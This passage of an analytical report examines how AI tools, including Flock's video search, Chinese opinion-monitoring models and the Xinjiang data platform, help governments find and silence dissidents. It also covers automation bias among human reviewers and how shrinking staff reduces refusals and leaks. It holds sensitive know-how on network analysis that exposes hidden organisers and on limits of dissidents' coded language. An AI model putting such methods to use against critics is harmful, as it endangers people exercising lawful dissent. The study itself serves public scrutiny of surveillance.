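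Keyword lists remain in use because they cost almost nothing to run. An operator can use one to catch the obvious cases and save the model for the rest, but the model would then miss anything the list lets through unread.

### Searching video by description

Language models now also let officers search a camera network's video by typing a description. In a common design, developers train a model on captioned pictures until a picture and its description produce similar lists of numbers. The system computes a list for each frame of video and another for the officer's description, then returns the frames whose lists are closest to the description's. Officers can therefore search for clothes, objects or gestures that nobody chose in advance to label.

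Flock Safety sells a search of this kind to American police under the name FreeForm. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some mentioned the target's race or signs of political affiliation. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* lists moderation tools, access controls and audit logs among the product's safeguards.

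The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, reports that 14 of the prompts behind another Flock tool require no number plate, name or physical description. An officer specifies a place, a time and a kind of behaviour, and the tool lists matching people or vehicles. It can also add their names and addresses. One prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which might help to catch a gang of shoplifters. The same search would also work for vehicles that visited three mosques or three union halls.

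The ACLU objects to a change in the purpose of Flock's cameras. They used to help police learn more about a vehicle already under suspicion, but software now scores everyone's driving patterns to flag vehicles as suspicious.

### Organisers who say nothing in public

Some of the people who matter most to a protest movement publish nothing. They introduce people to one another, pass on messages and find rooms for meetings. Records of who contacts whom may reveal them, even though reading public posts won't.

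In a hypothetical phone network, a student society, a union branch and a church choir each have five members, who all phone the others in their own group. A sixteenth person phones one member of each group. She has three contacts, fewer than anyone else, but any message from one group to another has to pass through her. Analysts can measure this with *betweenness*, the share of pairs of other people whose shortest connection runs through a given person. The other fifteen people form 105 pairs, and 75 of them link people in different groups, so her score is 71 per cent. Her three contacts score 42 per cent each, and everybody else scores zero.

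The calculation uses no message content, so encrypting the messages does not affect it if the phone company or app still records who contacted whom. Hussain recounts that the NSA's SKYNET programme used such records of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism.

Removing the names from a contact network offers little protection. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work that identified people from the pattern of their connections alone, and other work that found that the list of groups a person had joined was often unique. Cameras can also reveal connections. The Flock tool that WIRED investigated lets an officer enter one number plate and search for vehicles seen near it.

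A person's position in a network shows little about their purpose. A doctor, a journalist or the owner of a popular café may connect the three groups just as the organiser does. Analysts once had to investigate each one to tell them apart, which limited how many people they could consider. If the operator can also read their messages, a language model can do much of that work.

### Opinion monitoring in China

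ASPI's report gives the most detailed recent account of a state combining these methods. It draws on Chinese sources, including procurement documents, corporate filings and job advertisements. The Chinese government calls this work "public-opinion management". The work includes following online discussion, spotting topics that are gaining attention, suppressing some posts and promoting others.

Private companies do much of this work. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, says that its moderation system tracks users' behaviour as well as their posts and gives them risk scores. In Tencent's workplace software, the system can check group chats, nicknames and personal signatures. Baidu sells a platform in which AI sorts material first and people handle satire, coded speech and anything that depends heavily on context. The model is then trained on their decisions. A smaller company, Eefung,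 offers round-the-clock monitoring of social networks with early warnings.

Cameras are part of the same effort. A 2023 contract for Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, required software that would monitor crowds in real time and set off alarms. The contract did not specify which gatherings should trigger an alarm.

Minority languages have been a gap in this system. DeepSeek and other large Chinese commercial models perform poorly in them, and companies have little reason to improve them for markets that are small by Chinese standards. In a population of 1.4 billion, Uyghurs number about 12 million, Tibetans and Mongolians about 6 million each, and ethnic Koreans fewer than 2 million. Some of these people don't speak their group's language. Chinese-language filters therefore let through posts in these languages by millions of people whom the government distrusts.

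In 2023 China's Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its stated aims is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyse text, pictures, emoticons and video, detect new topics and measure sentiment. The laboratory also wants to apply the technology in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Many Uyghur and Tibetan exiles live in some of these countries and their neighbours, where Chinese police cannot reach them but such a system could still collect their public posts.

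It is uncertain how much of this works. In their chapter on policing and the courts, Ryan and colleagues warn that vendors and officials both have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do, and that some of what the chapter describes may be marketing or propaganda. The same caution applies to the laboratory, which describes its platform as a goal. Ryan and colleagues add that even exaggerated claims are useful evidence of what the authorities want.

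Evidence from outside China's own publicity supports this. Hussain recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China after their operators used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass the information to the Chinese authorities. This shows that somebody was building such a system, but it still needed debugging and may not have worked very well.

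### A target without a fixed definition

NIST can measure the accuracy of face recognition because each photograph in its tests shows a particular person. Opinion monitoring has no comparable public test, and there are few published figures on how accurately current models detect political stance or protest planning in real surveillance. ASPI reports that Eefung promises accurate early warnings, but gives no error rate.

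A good test of how well AI detects dissent would be hard to build because it would need private messages from frightened people who choose their words carefully, along with the truth about what they meant. Researchers can collect public posts whose authors state their opinions plainly, but these are easier to classify, just as Hacker News users who linked to their own LinkedIn pages were easier to identify. Current models can probably sort openly stated opinions well enough for a government that tolerates some mistakes, but there is no sound basis for estimating how well they detect a carefully hidden plan.

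Officials also decide what counts as dissent, since it has no objective definition, and the software applies their decision. Suppose an official instructs the system to flag messages that call for violence against ministers. If the official changes "violence against" to "the removal of", the system would start to flag supporters of the opposition party. If the instruction becomes to flag messages that "express contempt for" ministers, it would cover comedians and ordinary people who complain about the government. For each change, someone would have had to add new words to a keyword list or label new examples for an older classifier. With a language model, the official only has to edit the instruction. The operator can also run stored messages through the model again, so that a remark from last year is judged by the new definition.

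American police already choose their own targets in this way for more ordinary offences. *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People* (Biddle, 2026) reports that police searched the cameras in one Illinois town more than 1,200 times to investigate loitering. These searches did not require redesigning the network.

Vague instructions also make it hard to predict what a model will flag. Chinese regulations require AI providers to detect, restrict or remove content that "harms the national image" or "disrupts social order". A model given those phrases will classify every message, but based on patterns from its training that no official chose and few could describe. Someone writing a post cannot look up what will be flagged, and the official who issued the instruction may not know either.

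### Coded language and other ways to hide

People adapt to censors. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and protesters in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper. A keyword filter cannot detect a blank sheet, but a model that can interpret images may recognise the gesture if its training data included reports about earlier protests or if the operator describes it in the instructions.

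New codes are harder for a model to detect because it has nothing to connect them with. ASPI's review of more than 100 job advertisements suggests that Chinese companies still depend on people to spot them. Employers ask for "political acumen" and an eye for online trends, and expect reviewers to report new slang and coded references so that engineers can adjust the software. Some employers advertise for readers of Uyghur or Tibetan, which suggests that the models for those languages are not yet good enough to work alone. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer people as the technology improves.

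Thousands of strangers must understand a coded phrase before it can bring them to a square. By then a reviewer has probably noticed it too, and can add one line to the model's instructions explaining what it means. How quickly protesters can put a code to use therefore matters more than how clever it is. A new phrase may work for the few days before a march, even if the authorities can later use it to find everyone who repeated it.

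Small groups can use code words more effectively. If five friends agree in person that "the dentist" means the printing press, a model has almost no evidence of what they mean, as long as they mention the dentist no more often than other people do. But they have to meet first to agree on the code, and they can't use it to recruit people who don't already know it.

Writers can also make themselves harder to identify by posting less, as the film forum results show, but then they say less. Lermen and colleagues mention that language models can rewrite text to remove personal clues, but that traces remain in the content. For example, someone who argues every week about the same polluted river in the same small town is easy to identify, even if a model rewords every post.

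## What the human overseers do and what changes when fewer are needed

How carefully an overseer checks a flag depends partly on how many he has to review, and a government can cut that number by adding software.

### How many officers the flags require

Suppose a country of 100 million people screens everyone for membership of a group that includes 0.1 per cent of the population, or 100,000 people. With 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, the software correctly flags 90,000 people and wrongly flags 999,000. Precision is about 8 per cent, as in the town of 10,000 with ten plotters, but the mistakes now affect almost a million people.

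If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the 1,089,000 flags take 181,500 hours. If each officer works 1,800 hours a year, the government needs about 101 officers to review them all in a year.

It could instead pass the flags to a second AI stage, such as a slower and more expensive model that reads each flagged person's whole file. Suppose this model keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and only 10 per cent of the false ones.

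| | One AI stage | Two AI stages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90,000 | 81,000 |
| False flags | 999,000 | 99,900 |
| Precision | 8% | 45% |
| Officer-years of review | 101 | 17 |

The second stage misses 9,000 people whom the first had found, which lowers overall recall from 90 to 81 per cent. The saving also depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both misread the same sarcastic remarks as threats, the second model will keep most of the resulting false flags.

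These figures are for screening the population once, but universal surveillance is continuous. If the software raised as many new flags every day, review would take about 36,800 officers with one stage and 6,100 with two. A real system would probably need fewer, because many daily flags would concern the same people and the operator could suppress the repeats. Even 36,800 officers would be well under half the Stasi's full-time staff in 1989, for a population six times East Germany's.

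Reducing the time spent on each flag saves as much labour as reducing the number of flags. Investigative reports said Israeli analysts spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets. At that rate, a single screening with one AI stage would take about three officer-years. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds are probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. On either account, commanders rather than individual analysts decided how much doubt about a target was tolerable.

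### When a government can skip the review

A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people could act on all 1,089,000 flags without any reviewers. It would punish all 90,000 people the software had correctly flagged, along with about eleven innocent people for each of them.

Whether reviewing flags saves labour depends on the punishment. Software can block a train ticket, close an account or send a warning at almost no cost, so reviewing the flags first would be the main expense. Prison is far more expensive. If a prison system needs one employee for every ten prisoners, holding everyone flagged would take about 109,000 employees. If 101 reviewers could perfectly separate the correct flags from the false ones, the prisons would need only 9,000. So even a ruler indifferent to innocent people has a reason to review flags before imprisoning anyone, but hardly any reason to do so before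 imposing a cheap penalty.

This reasoning assumes that the ruler wants to punish only the people in the target group. If he also wants everyone else to be afraid, the false accusations help him, and careful review would work against his aim.

### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Governments often present human review as the main protection against a machine's errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for such review. He concluded that most research contradicts the documents' assumption that people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong.

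Much of this research concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. It leads people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. In a monitoring station, an officer might accept a mistaken flag, or might ignore a real threat because the software had not flagged it.

Police have made the first of these mistakes with face recognition. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), the software had returned 243 possible matches, and the examiner chose the one ranked ninth.

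The same paper describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners chose from lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. With longer lists, they made more false identifications and found the right person less often. Another study compared older and newer algorithms and found that the more accurate ones made the examiner's job harder, because the wrong faces they returned looked more like the right one. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), research sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, also found that reviewers' ability to spot false matches depends on the algorithm and its security settings. So although better software makes fewer mistakes, people may be less able to catch the ones that remain.

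Kahn and her co-authors tested how readily people follow wrong advice. Their subjects were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Each subject had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the subject then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer.

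In the easier rounds, subjects could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, about 18 per cent of the public and 8 per cent of the cadets switched to the wrong answer. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. They may have done so because they were sure of their first answer, rather than because they distrusted the AI.

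If overseers accepted false flags at the cadets' rate, about 83,000 of the 999,000 innocent people flagged in the one-stage example would still be flagged after review. Even if the overseers kept every correct flag, precision would rise only to about 52 per cent. Review at this standard would clear the great majority of the innocent people but leave almost as many innocent people as real targets under suspicion.

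Task design also affects how carefully people check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they reported a mistake accepted more wrong suggestions than the others did. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and sceptics found more of the errors. A government could use these findings to make checking more careful, or it could get more flags confirmed by hiring officers who admire the software and requiring a written explanation for each dismissal.

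Other evidence is less discouraging. A 2025 review of research on explaining AI decisions, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. All four studies that found no bias had tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and three other studies that used experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, concluded that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Green also mentions an American child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of its algorithm's errors.

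Professional overseers with enough time might therefore catch more mistakes than the experiments on students and online workers suggest. But they might also use their discretion to make decisions harsher. Green cites research showing that American judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score.

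Green also objects that requiring a person to make the final decision lets an agency adopt a bad algorithm and then blame a junior employee when it does harm, although senior officials chose the system and set its goals. This objection would hold even if human review worked fairly well. Green would require the agency to show that the proposed review works, and to obtain democratic approval, before adopting an algorithm.

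Almost all of this research assumes there is a right answer. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and a face either belongs to the suspect or doesn't. An officer judging whether someone is "untrustworthy" can't check his decision against any such fact, so he can only try to apply the definition his superiors want.

### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang is the best-documented case of officers working in this way. In early 2018, the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the group's report, describes the results. The researchers could not log in, so they learned what instructions officials receive through the app but little about the central computers that send them.

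The platform collects data from several kinds of source:

- **Cameras and checkpoints.** Some cameras recognise faces, and some checkpoints secretly record identifying codes from the phones of people passing through.
- **Everyday services.** The platform draws on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Drivers have to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol, while cameras read their number plates.
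- **Officials.** They enter details such as a person's height, blood type, bank account, relatives and religious practice. Since 2014, the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit people at home regularly, and the information from these visits also goes into the platform.

Many of the flags appear to come from simple rules. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the platform prompts an officer to investigate. It also flags people whose phones have disappeared from the network, who have stayed abroad "too long" or who are related to someone with a new phone number. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officials are also suspicious of people who avoid their neighbours or often leave home by the back door.

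The electricity check shows how work is split between the platform and the officer. The platform sends the officer an alert with the dates and meter readings. The officer questions the householder and selects an explanation from a menu that includes new appliances, building work, farming and "no explanation". The officer then records whether the police should investigate further, and why.

Officers at checkpoints can be instructed to collect information about a person, hold him for interrogation or arrest him immediately. When they check a car that the platform has flagged, they must give a reason on the form if they decide that *no* further check is needed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, this kind of extra work made people accept more mistakes.

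The platform also monitors the officials. The app records their location when they submit a report and scores them on how well they complete their tasks. Failing to meet the campaign's demands can be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detain officials they consider disloyal. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Translation of Integrated Operating Platform Work Instructions*, a translated training document for low-ranking staff, shows how they pass information about suspects, including students abroad, from one administrative unit to another.

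### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform gave local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017. The leaked bulletin is one of the China Cables, secret documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained and published with media partners in 2019.

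| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Detained them on criminal charges | 706 | 3% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not stated | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" meant an internment camp. ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation* gives the same figure of 15,683. Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019), the version published by a Tunisian partner outlet, also repeats the figures for flags and criminal detentions. In the English translation, the four prefectures' counts of flagged people add up to 200 more than the stated total, so the shares are approximate.

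The bulletin has no category for people whom officials investigated and cleared. Any such people could only be among the 419 it does not account for. The bulletin attributes the shortfall in detentions to practical difficulties: some people had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some suspects were dead people whose identity documents others were using. It also describes public officials and university students as "difficult to handle". The bulletin treats these cases as a failure of local checking, and in a handwritten note Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, orders more intensive examinations.

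A specialist in authenticating Chinese government documents told the journalists that these documents fully matched the official templates he knew. The Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the centres provided vocational training to prevent terrorism.

Human Rights Watch's *China big data program targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a list from Aksu prefecture that gives officials' reasons for detaining more than 2,000 people whom the platform had flagged. One woman on the list, "Ms. T", had received four calls from her sister's foreign number. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, but did not allege that anyone in this group had planned or committed violence. They listed about four in five of this group only as relatives of someone else under suspicion.

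Human review in Xinjiang therefore did little to protect lawful behaviour, because the official criteria counted that behaviour as suspicious. Even a perfectly careful officer would have confirmed that Ms. T had received the calls.

An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch how the review changed over time. At first, officials arrested people for offences such as spreading terrorist videos. Later, each locality had a quota of arrests, and officials filled it with drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy. Later still, officials rarely marked anyone as suspicious. When the platform lost track of a villager, officials visited him and suggested that he had spent the past few days working in the fields. If he agreed, they recorded that answer and left.

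The official wasn't sure whether he and his colleagues did this out of conscience or tiredness, and the result for the villager was the same either way. But the officials who invented reasons to release people had earlier invented reasons to arrest them, and they changed only after a campaign had interned up to a million people.

### Refusals and leaks

Some people think a ruler who needs a large staff has to be more cautious. Employees may refuse an order, pretend to carry it out, tell a journalist or change sides, and a ruler who expects this may not give the order. If AI does the employees' work, he no longer has to worry about what they will accept.

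An important example is Leipzig, where about 70,000 people marched against the East German government on 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall fell. The authorities had some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready to stop them, though some militiamen had refused to report for duty. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other well-known citizens in an appeal for peaceful dialogue, which the city's loudspeakers broadcast. The acting local party leader asked Berlin for instructions and, when no clear answer came in time, ordered his forces to hold back.

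Refusal was only one reason for this outcome. The crowd was much larger than the authorities had expected, and the Soviet Union had shown little interest in rescuing the East German leadership. Most of those who held back were commanders or men who would have had to attack people in the street. The Stasi's surveillance staff had read letters and met informants for decades without any comparable refusal. Opening someone's post is probably less distressing than shooting into a crowd, and the person who opens it may never learn what happens to the writer.

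Four months earlier in Beijing, Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities replaced him, a court martial sent him to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. A person's refusal stops a government only if the government can't replace that person or if many others refuse too.

A single person can be enough for a leak. Edward Snowden was one contractor among many thousands of people with access to American intelligence systems. The public knows about the week in June 2017 because somebody leaked the bulletins, and the Aksu list came from an anonymous source in Xinjiang. The two Xinjiang leaks made the Chinese government's description of the camps much harder to believe, although they did not get the camps closed.

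The fewer reviewers there are, the less likely it is that one of them will leak. Suppose each reviewer has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. With the 6,100 reviewers who would handle daily flags after two AI stages, the chance of at least one leak that year is over 99 per cent. With 101 reviewers it is about 10 per cent, and with 17 it is less than 2 per cent. AI would therefore have to replace nearly all of a large staff before it gave the ruler much protection from leaks.

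The assumption that every reviewer is equally likely to leak probably understates how much a smaller staff protects the ruler from leaks. A ruler who needs only 17 people can choose the most loyal, pay them well and watch them closely. But each of them may have access to far more material. Snowden could copy so many documents because his job as a systems administrator gave him unusually broad access.

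### Overseers who abuse their access

Human discretion also harms people whom nobody in authority wanted to target. In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA's inspector general described 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. Several had spied on partners or former partners. On his first day with access to the system, one employee searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and said he had only wanted to practise.

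Twelve cases in a decade is few for such a large agency, but the count includes only misuse that the agency discovered and confirmed. Some of the employees admitted it themselves, a few of them during lie-detector tests. People who kept quiet and passed their tests would not be counted.

Replacing such employees with software would protect the people they might spy on, such as former girlfriends, but it would also remove employees who might refuse to help with an illegal programme. Which effect is larger depends on who controls the system. Under a government that mostly obeys the law, rogue analysts may be the main danger to ordinary people, and taking away their access would be a clear improvement. If the government wants to persecute its critics, a lazy or sympathetic officer may be the only person who helps them.

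Close supervision of officers, like the monitoring Bostrom proposed, has the same drawback. It can expose an officer who searches for his former partner, but in Xinjiang the authorities use location records and scores to make officials do what the campaign demands. An official can protect a villager by accepting a false story about working in the fields, but only while nobody checks the story against the location of the villager's phone. AI can check every report this way, so it could remove much of the officials' discretion without replacing any of them.

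### How much China still depends on people

The political scientist Minxin Pei (2024) argues in *The Sentinel State* that the Chinese government's surveillance depends much more on organisation than on advanced technology. Using local yearbooks, police records and other official publications, he describes a system in which several police and security agencies share the work with party branches, universities, employers and neighbourhood committees. He estimates that informants make up roughly 1 per cent of the population, or well over ten million people. That is about the same share as in East Germany in 1989, although the Stasi had far fewer cameras, phones and computers.

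Pei also explains that the party spreads surveillance across many organisations to prevent any one of them from becoming too powerful. A secret police force strong enough to crush all opposition might also be strong enough to threaten the leader. AI would give a ruler another way to deal with this problem, since a model that reads reports can't organise a coup, although the people who control it might.

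The evidence from Xinjiang supports Pei's view that technology has not replaced people. Somebody had to act on each of the platform's flags, so automating the search for suspects increased the demand for officials. Human Rights Watch doubted in 2019 that the authorities could sustain so many laborious investigations, and the official it interviewed later said that staff could not finish their checks if they took them all seriously. One of the China Cables experts described the platform as replacing human judgement with artificial intelligence. That seems exaggerated for 2017, because the app used simple rules and gave officials a long list of manual tasks.

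However, most of Pei's evidence and nearly everything known about the Xinjiang platform predate the wide use of language models. Much of the work the platform created was clerical. Officials asked standard questions, compared the answers with records and wrote short reports. Current models could do most of this by phone or text message, and officials could be sent to visit only the people whose answers were inconsistent. Ryan and colleagues found that AI already does much of the work of online censorship, which takes place entirely on a screen, while people mainly supply political and cultural judgement.

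A government would still need people to make arrests. Suppose it decided to detain all 180,900 people still flagged after two stages of AI screening, and each arrest took four officers four hours. The arrests would take about 1,600 officer-years, almost a hundred times as much labour as reviewing the flags. At one employee for every ten prisoners, guarding the detainees would take another 18,000 people. The government would also need engineers to repair cameras, connect databases and keep the models running.

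Cutting review from 101 officer-years to 17 therefore barely changes how many people the ruler depends on, but it has a greater effect on what those people know. A reviewer who reads the file can see that the "extremist" is a woman whose sister phoned her from abroad. The officers who arrest her may have only a name, an address and an assurance that the system has identified a threat, so they have less reason to refuse and less to tell a journalist.

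Some penalties need hardly any people to enforce them. If software cancels a passport or blocks a bank account, no one has to make an arrest or guard a cell. The technicians who keep the system running may then be the only employees who could stop it, and they may never see the names of the people it punishes.

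## From being noticed to being silenced

Once software has flagged a dissident and an officer has confirmed the flag, the government has to decide how to respond. Prison is the most visible choice, but it is expensive and can make an unknown critic famous. Other measures cost less and attract less attention.

### Ways of acting on a flag

Police can stop people before they protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how Chinese police do this with the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that predates modern AI. Its targets include petitioners, who travel to higher authorities to complain about local officials. When a blacklisted petitioner books a train ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop him. Xu, a political scientist, learned this from an official in Sichuan in 2015. Buying a ticket is not a crime, and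 if the police succeed, journalists have no protest to report.

Punishing people after a protest instead of during it gives the police more time. They can film a crowd that is too large to arrest, identify the people in it over the following weeks, and begin with whoever gave the speeches.

A government can also take away a job, a visa or the ability to travel. In 2004, the Venezuelan government gave officials an easy-to-use program called Maisanta, which listed several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez from office. Xu cites research showing that these voters' earnings then fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. No court had to convict them, and an official who turned down an applicant could give some other reason.

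Quiet warnings take even less effort. An officer who visits a student at home and mentions last Friday's march shows her, without arresting her, that the police can recognise her. Chinese police made such visits after the 2022 protests. Xu argues that rulers have good reason to publicise a few cases as a deterrent and hide the rest, because a full list would reveal how many people oppose them.

The police can also break up a group without arresting its members. A Stasi directive from 1976 recommended damaging people's reputations, arranging for them to fail at work and making friends suspect one another. The Stasi called this *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. It took a lot of work, because officers had to learn who trusted whom before they could undermine that trust. Officers could now get much of that knowledge from contact records and language models.

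### Face recognition and unrest in China

It is hard to measure whether surveillance prevents protests, because governments buy more of it where they expect trouble. The cities with the most surveillance AI might therefore have the most unrest, even if the AI reduces it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used the weather to get around this problem.

The four economists collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Among nearly three million government contracts, they also found 28,023 between public security agencies and face recognition companies. Prefectures, the administrative level below provinces, bought more AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically fall from their average), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

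To find out whether the purchases worked, the economists needed a cause of unrest that the police did not control. They used weather, which can keep people at home, make it harder to deploy police or create hardship that people protest about. They used a statistical method to search 18 weather variables for the combinations that best predicted unrest, accounting for same-day unrest elsewhere in China. They could then compare unrest in prefectures with more and less police AI when the weather was equally favourable to protest.

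In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one standard deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the rise was about 0.69, or a quarter less. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras halved the effect of the weather, although cameras alone made no measurable difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-security bodies had no significant effect either, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

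The main estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so prefectures with more police AI may have differed in ways the economists did not measure. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and nearly half were threats, such as threats of a boycott. Censorship could also have affected the news reports, though the results were similar for all three kinds of event, which the authorities probably censor to different degrees.

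Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later and put a larger share of their recruits in desk jobs. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest were producing about 49 per cent more software two years later, some of it for commercial customers. Protests therefore led to contracts that helped fund better tools against later protests, in China and perhaps elsewhere. In a 2023 working paper on exports, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest.

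### Arrests instead of welfare

*AI-tocracy* measures unrest but not what happened to the people who might have caused it. Xu's study looks at arrests, and starts from a theory about what a ruler knows. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has to buy off discontent with benefits for everyone, such as clinics and pensions. These benefits satisfy the moderates, and the committed opponents are too few to hold a large protest without the moderates. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them instead, which costs less.

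Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties, which completed parts of the Golden Shield at different times. The first phase consisted of population databases, identity checks at places such as hotels and stations, and keyword monitoring of websites. Counties that had it by the end of 2005 then raised their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4 to 12 per cent more than other counties did, depending on the statistical method. This spending did not include the cost of the Golden Shield.

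The second phase put networks of street cameras into about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu used a database of political prisoners to compare these counties with others. The cameras added roughly 0.1 prisoners per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. That is a large relative increase but only about 60 extra recorded prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, which may be enough for a policy of arresting organisers.

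Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties that had completed the first phase. The shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60 per cent larger than the extra money for security, so the counties did not simply move money from one budget to the other. Counties with the cameras had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had.

Grain output was about 5 per cent lower in the camera counties, and cotton output was about 12 per cent lower. Xu treats this as a sign that the government was investing less in farming. It could also mean that these counties were urbanising faster than the others and changing for reasons unrelated to cameras. The number of prisoners in the two groups became similar again in 2017. Xu could not tell whether this was because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

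Most of the systems in the study used little or no AI, so the study is evidence about digital surveillance in general. AI should strengthen the effect if it makes committed opponents easier to identify. Xu's finding that security budgets grew is compatible with the later finding that police departments with AI hired fewer people, since the spending data end in 2007 and include much more than police wages.

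### A cardboard protester in Moscow

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for taking part in peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the charge. The next day, police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel. They took screenshots, identified Glukhin and obtained footage from metro stations. A week after the journey, police arrested him in the metro. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly assembled" object.

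People noticed the protest, decided that it was an offence, made the arrest and imposed the fine. Face recognition software probably matched the pictures to a name and then found Glukhin among the metro's millions of passengers. He said the arresting officers told him that face recognition cameras had identified him. The Russian court decisions did not mention the technology, and Russian law did not require the police to record such searches. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition, partly because the government did not deny it.

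A week-long search for a man with a cardboard figure would once have been a poor use of detectives' time. Face recognition reduced the work enough to make it practical to pursue an offence that ended in a small fine.

### Screening a crowd in Delhi

Indian police have used the same technology to keep protesters away from an event. In December 2019, during large protests against a new citizenship law, *The Indian Express* reported that Delhi police had extracted faces from their footage of demonstrations and used face recognition to screen people arriving at a rally for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Officers chose whose faces to look for and stood at the entrances, while the software compared each arrival with those faces.

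Delhi police had acquired the software the year before to help find missing children. They needed only a new set of photographs to use it on protesters.

### How American officials chose whom to deport

The American programme "Catch and Revoke" takes its name from a cable that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent to diplomatic posts on 28 February 2025. He told consular officers to monitor visa holders through law enforcement databases and, in general, to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. In March, Rubio said the administration might already have revoked more than 300 student visas (ABC News, 2025).

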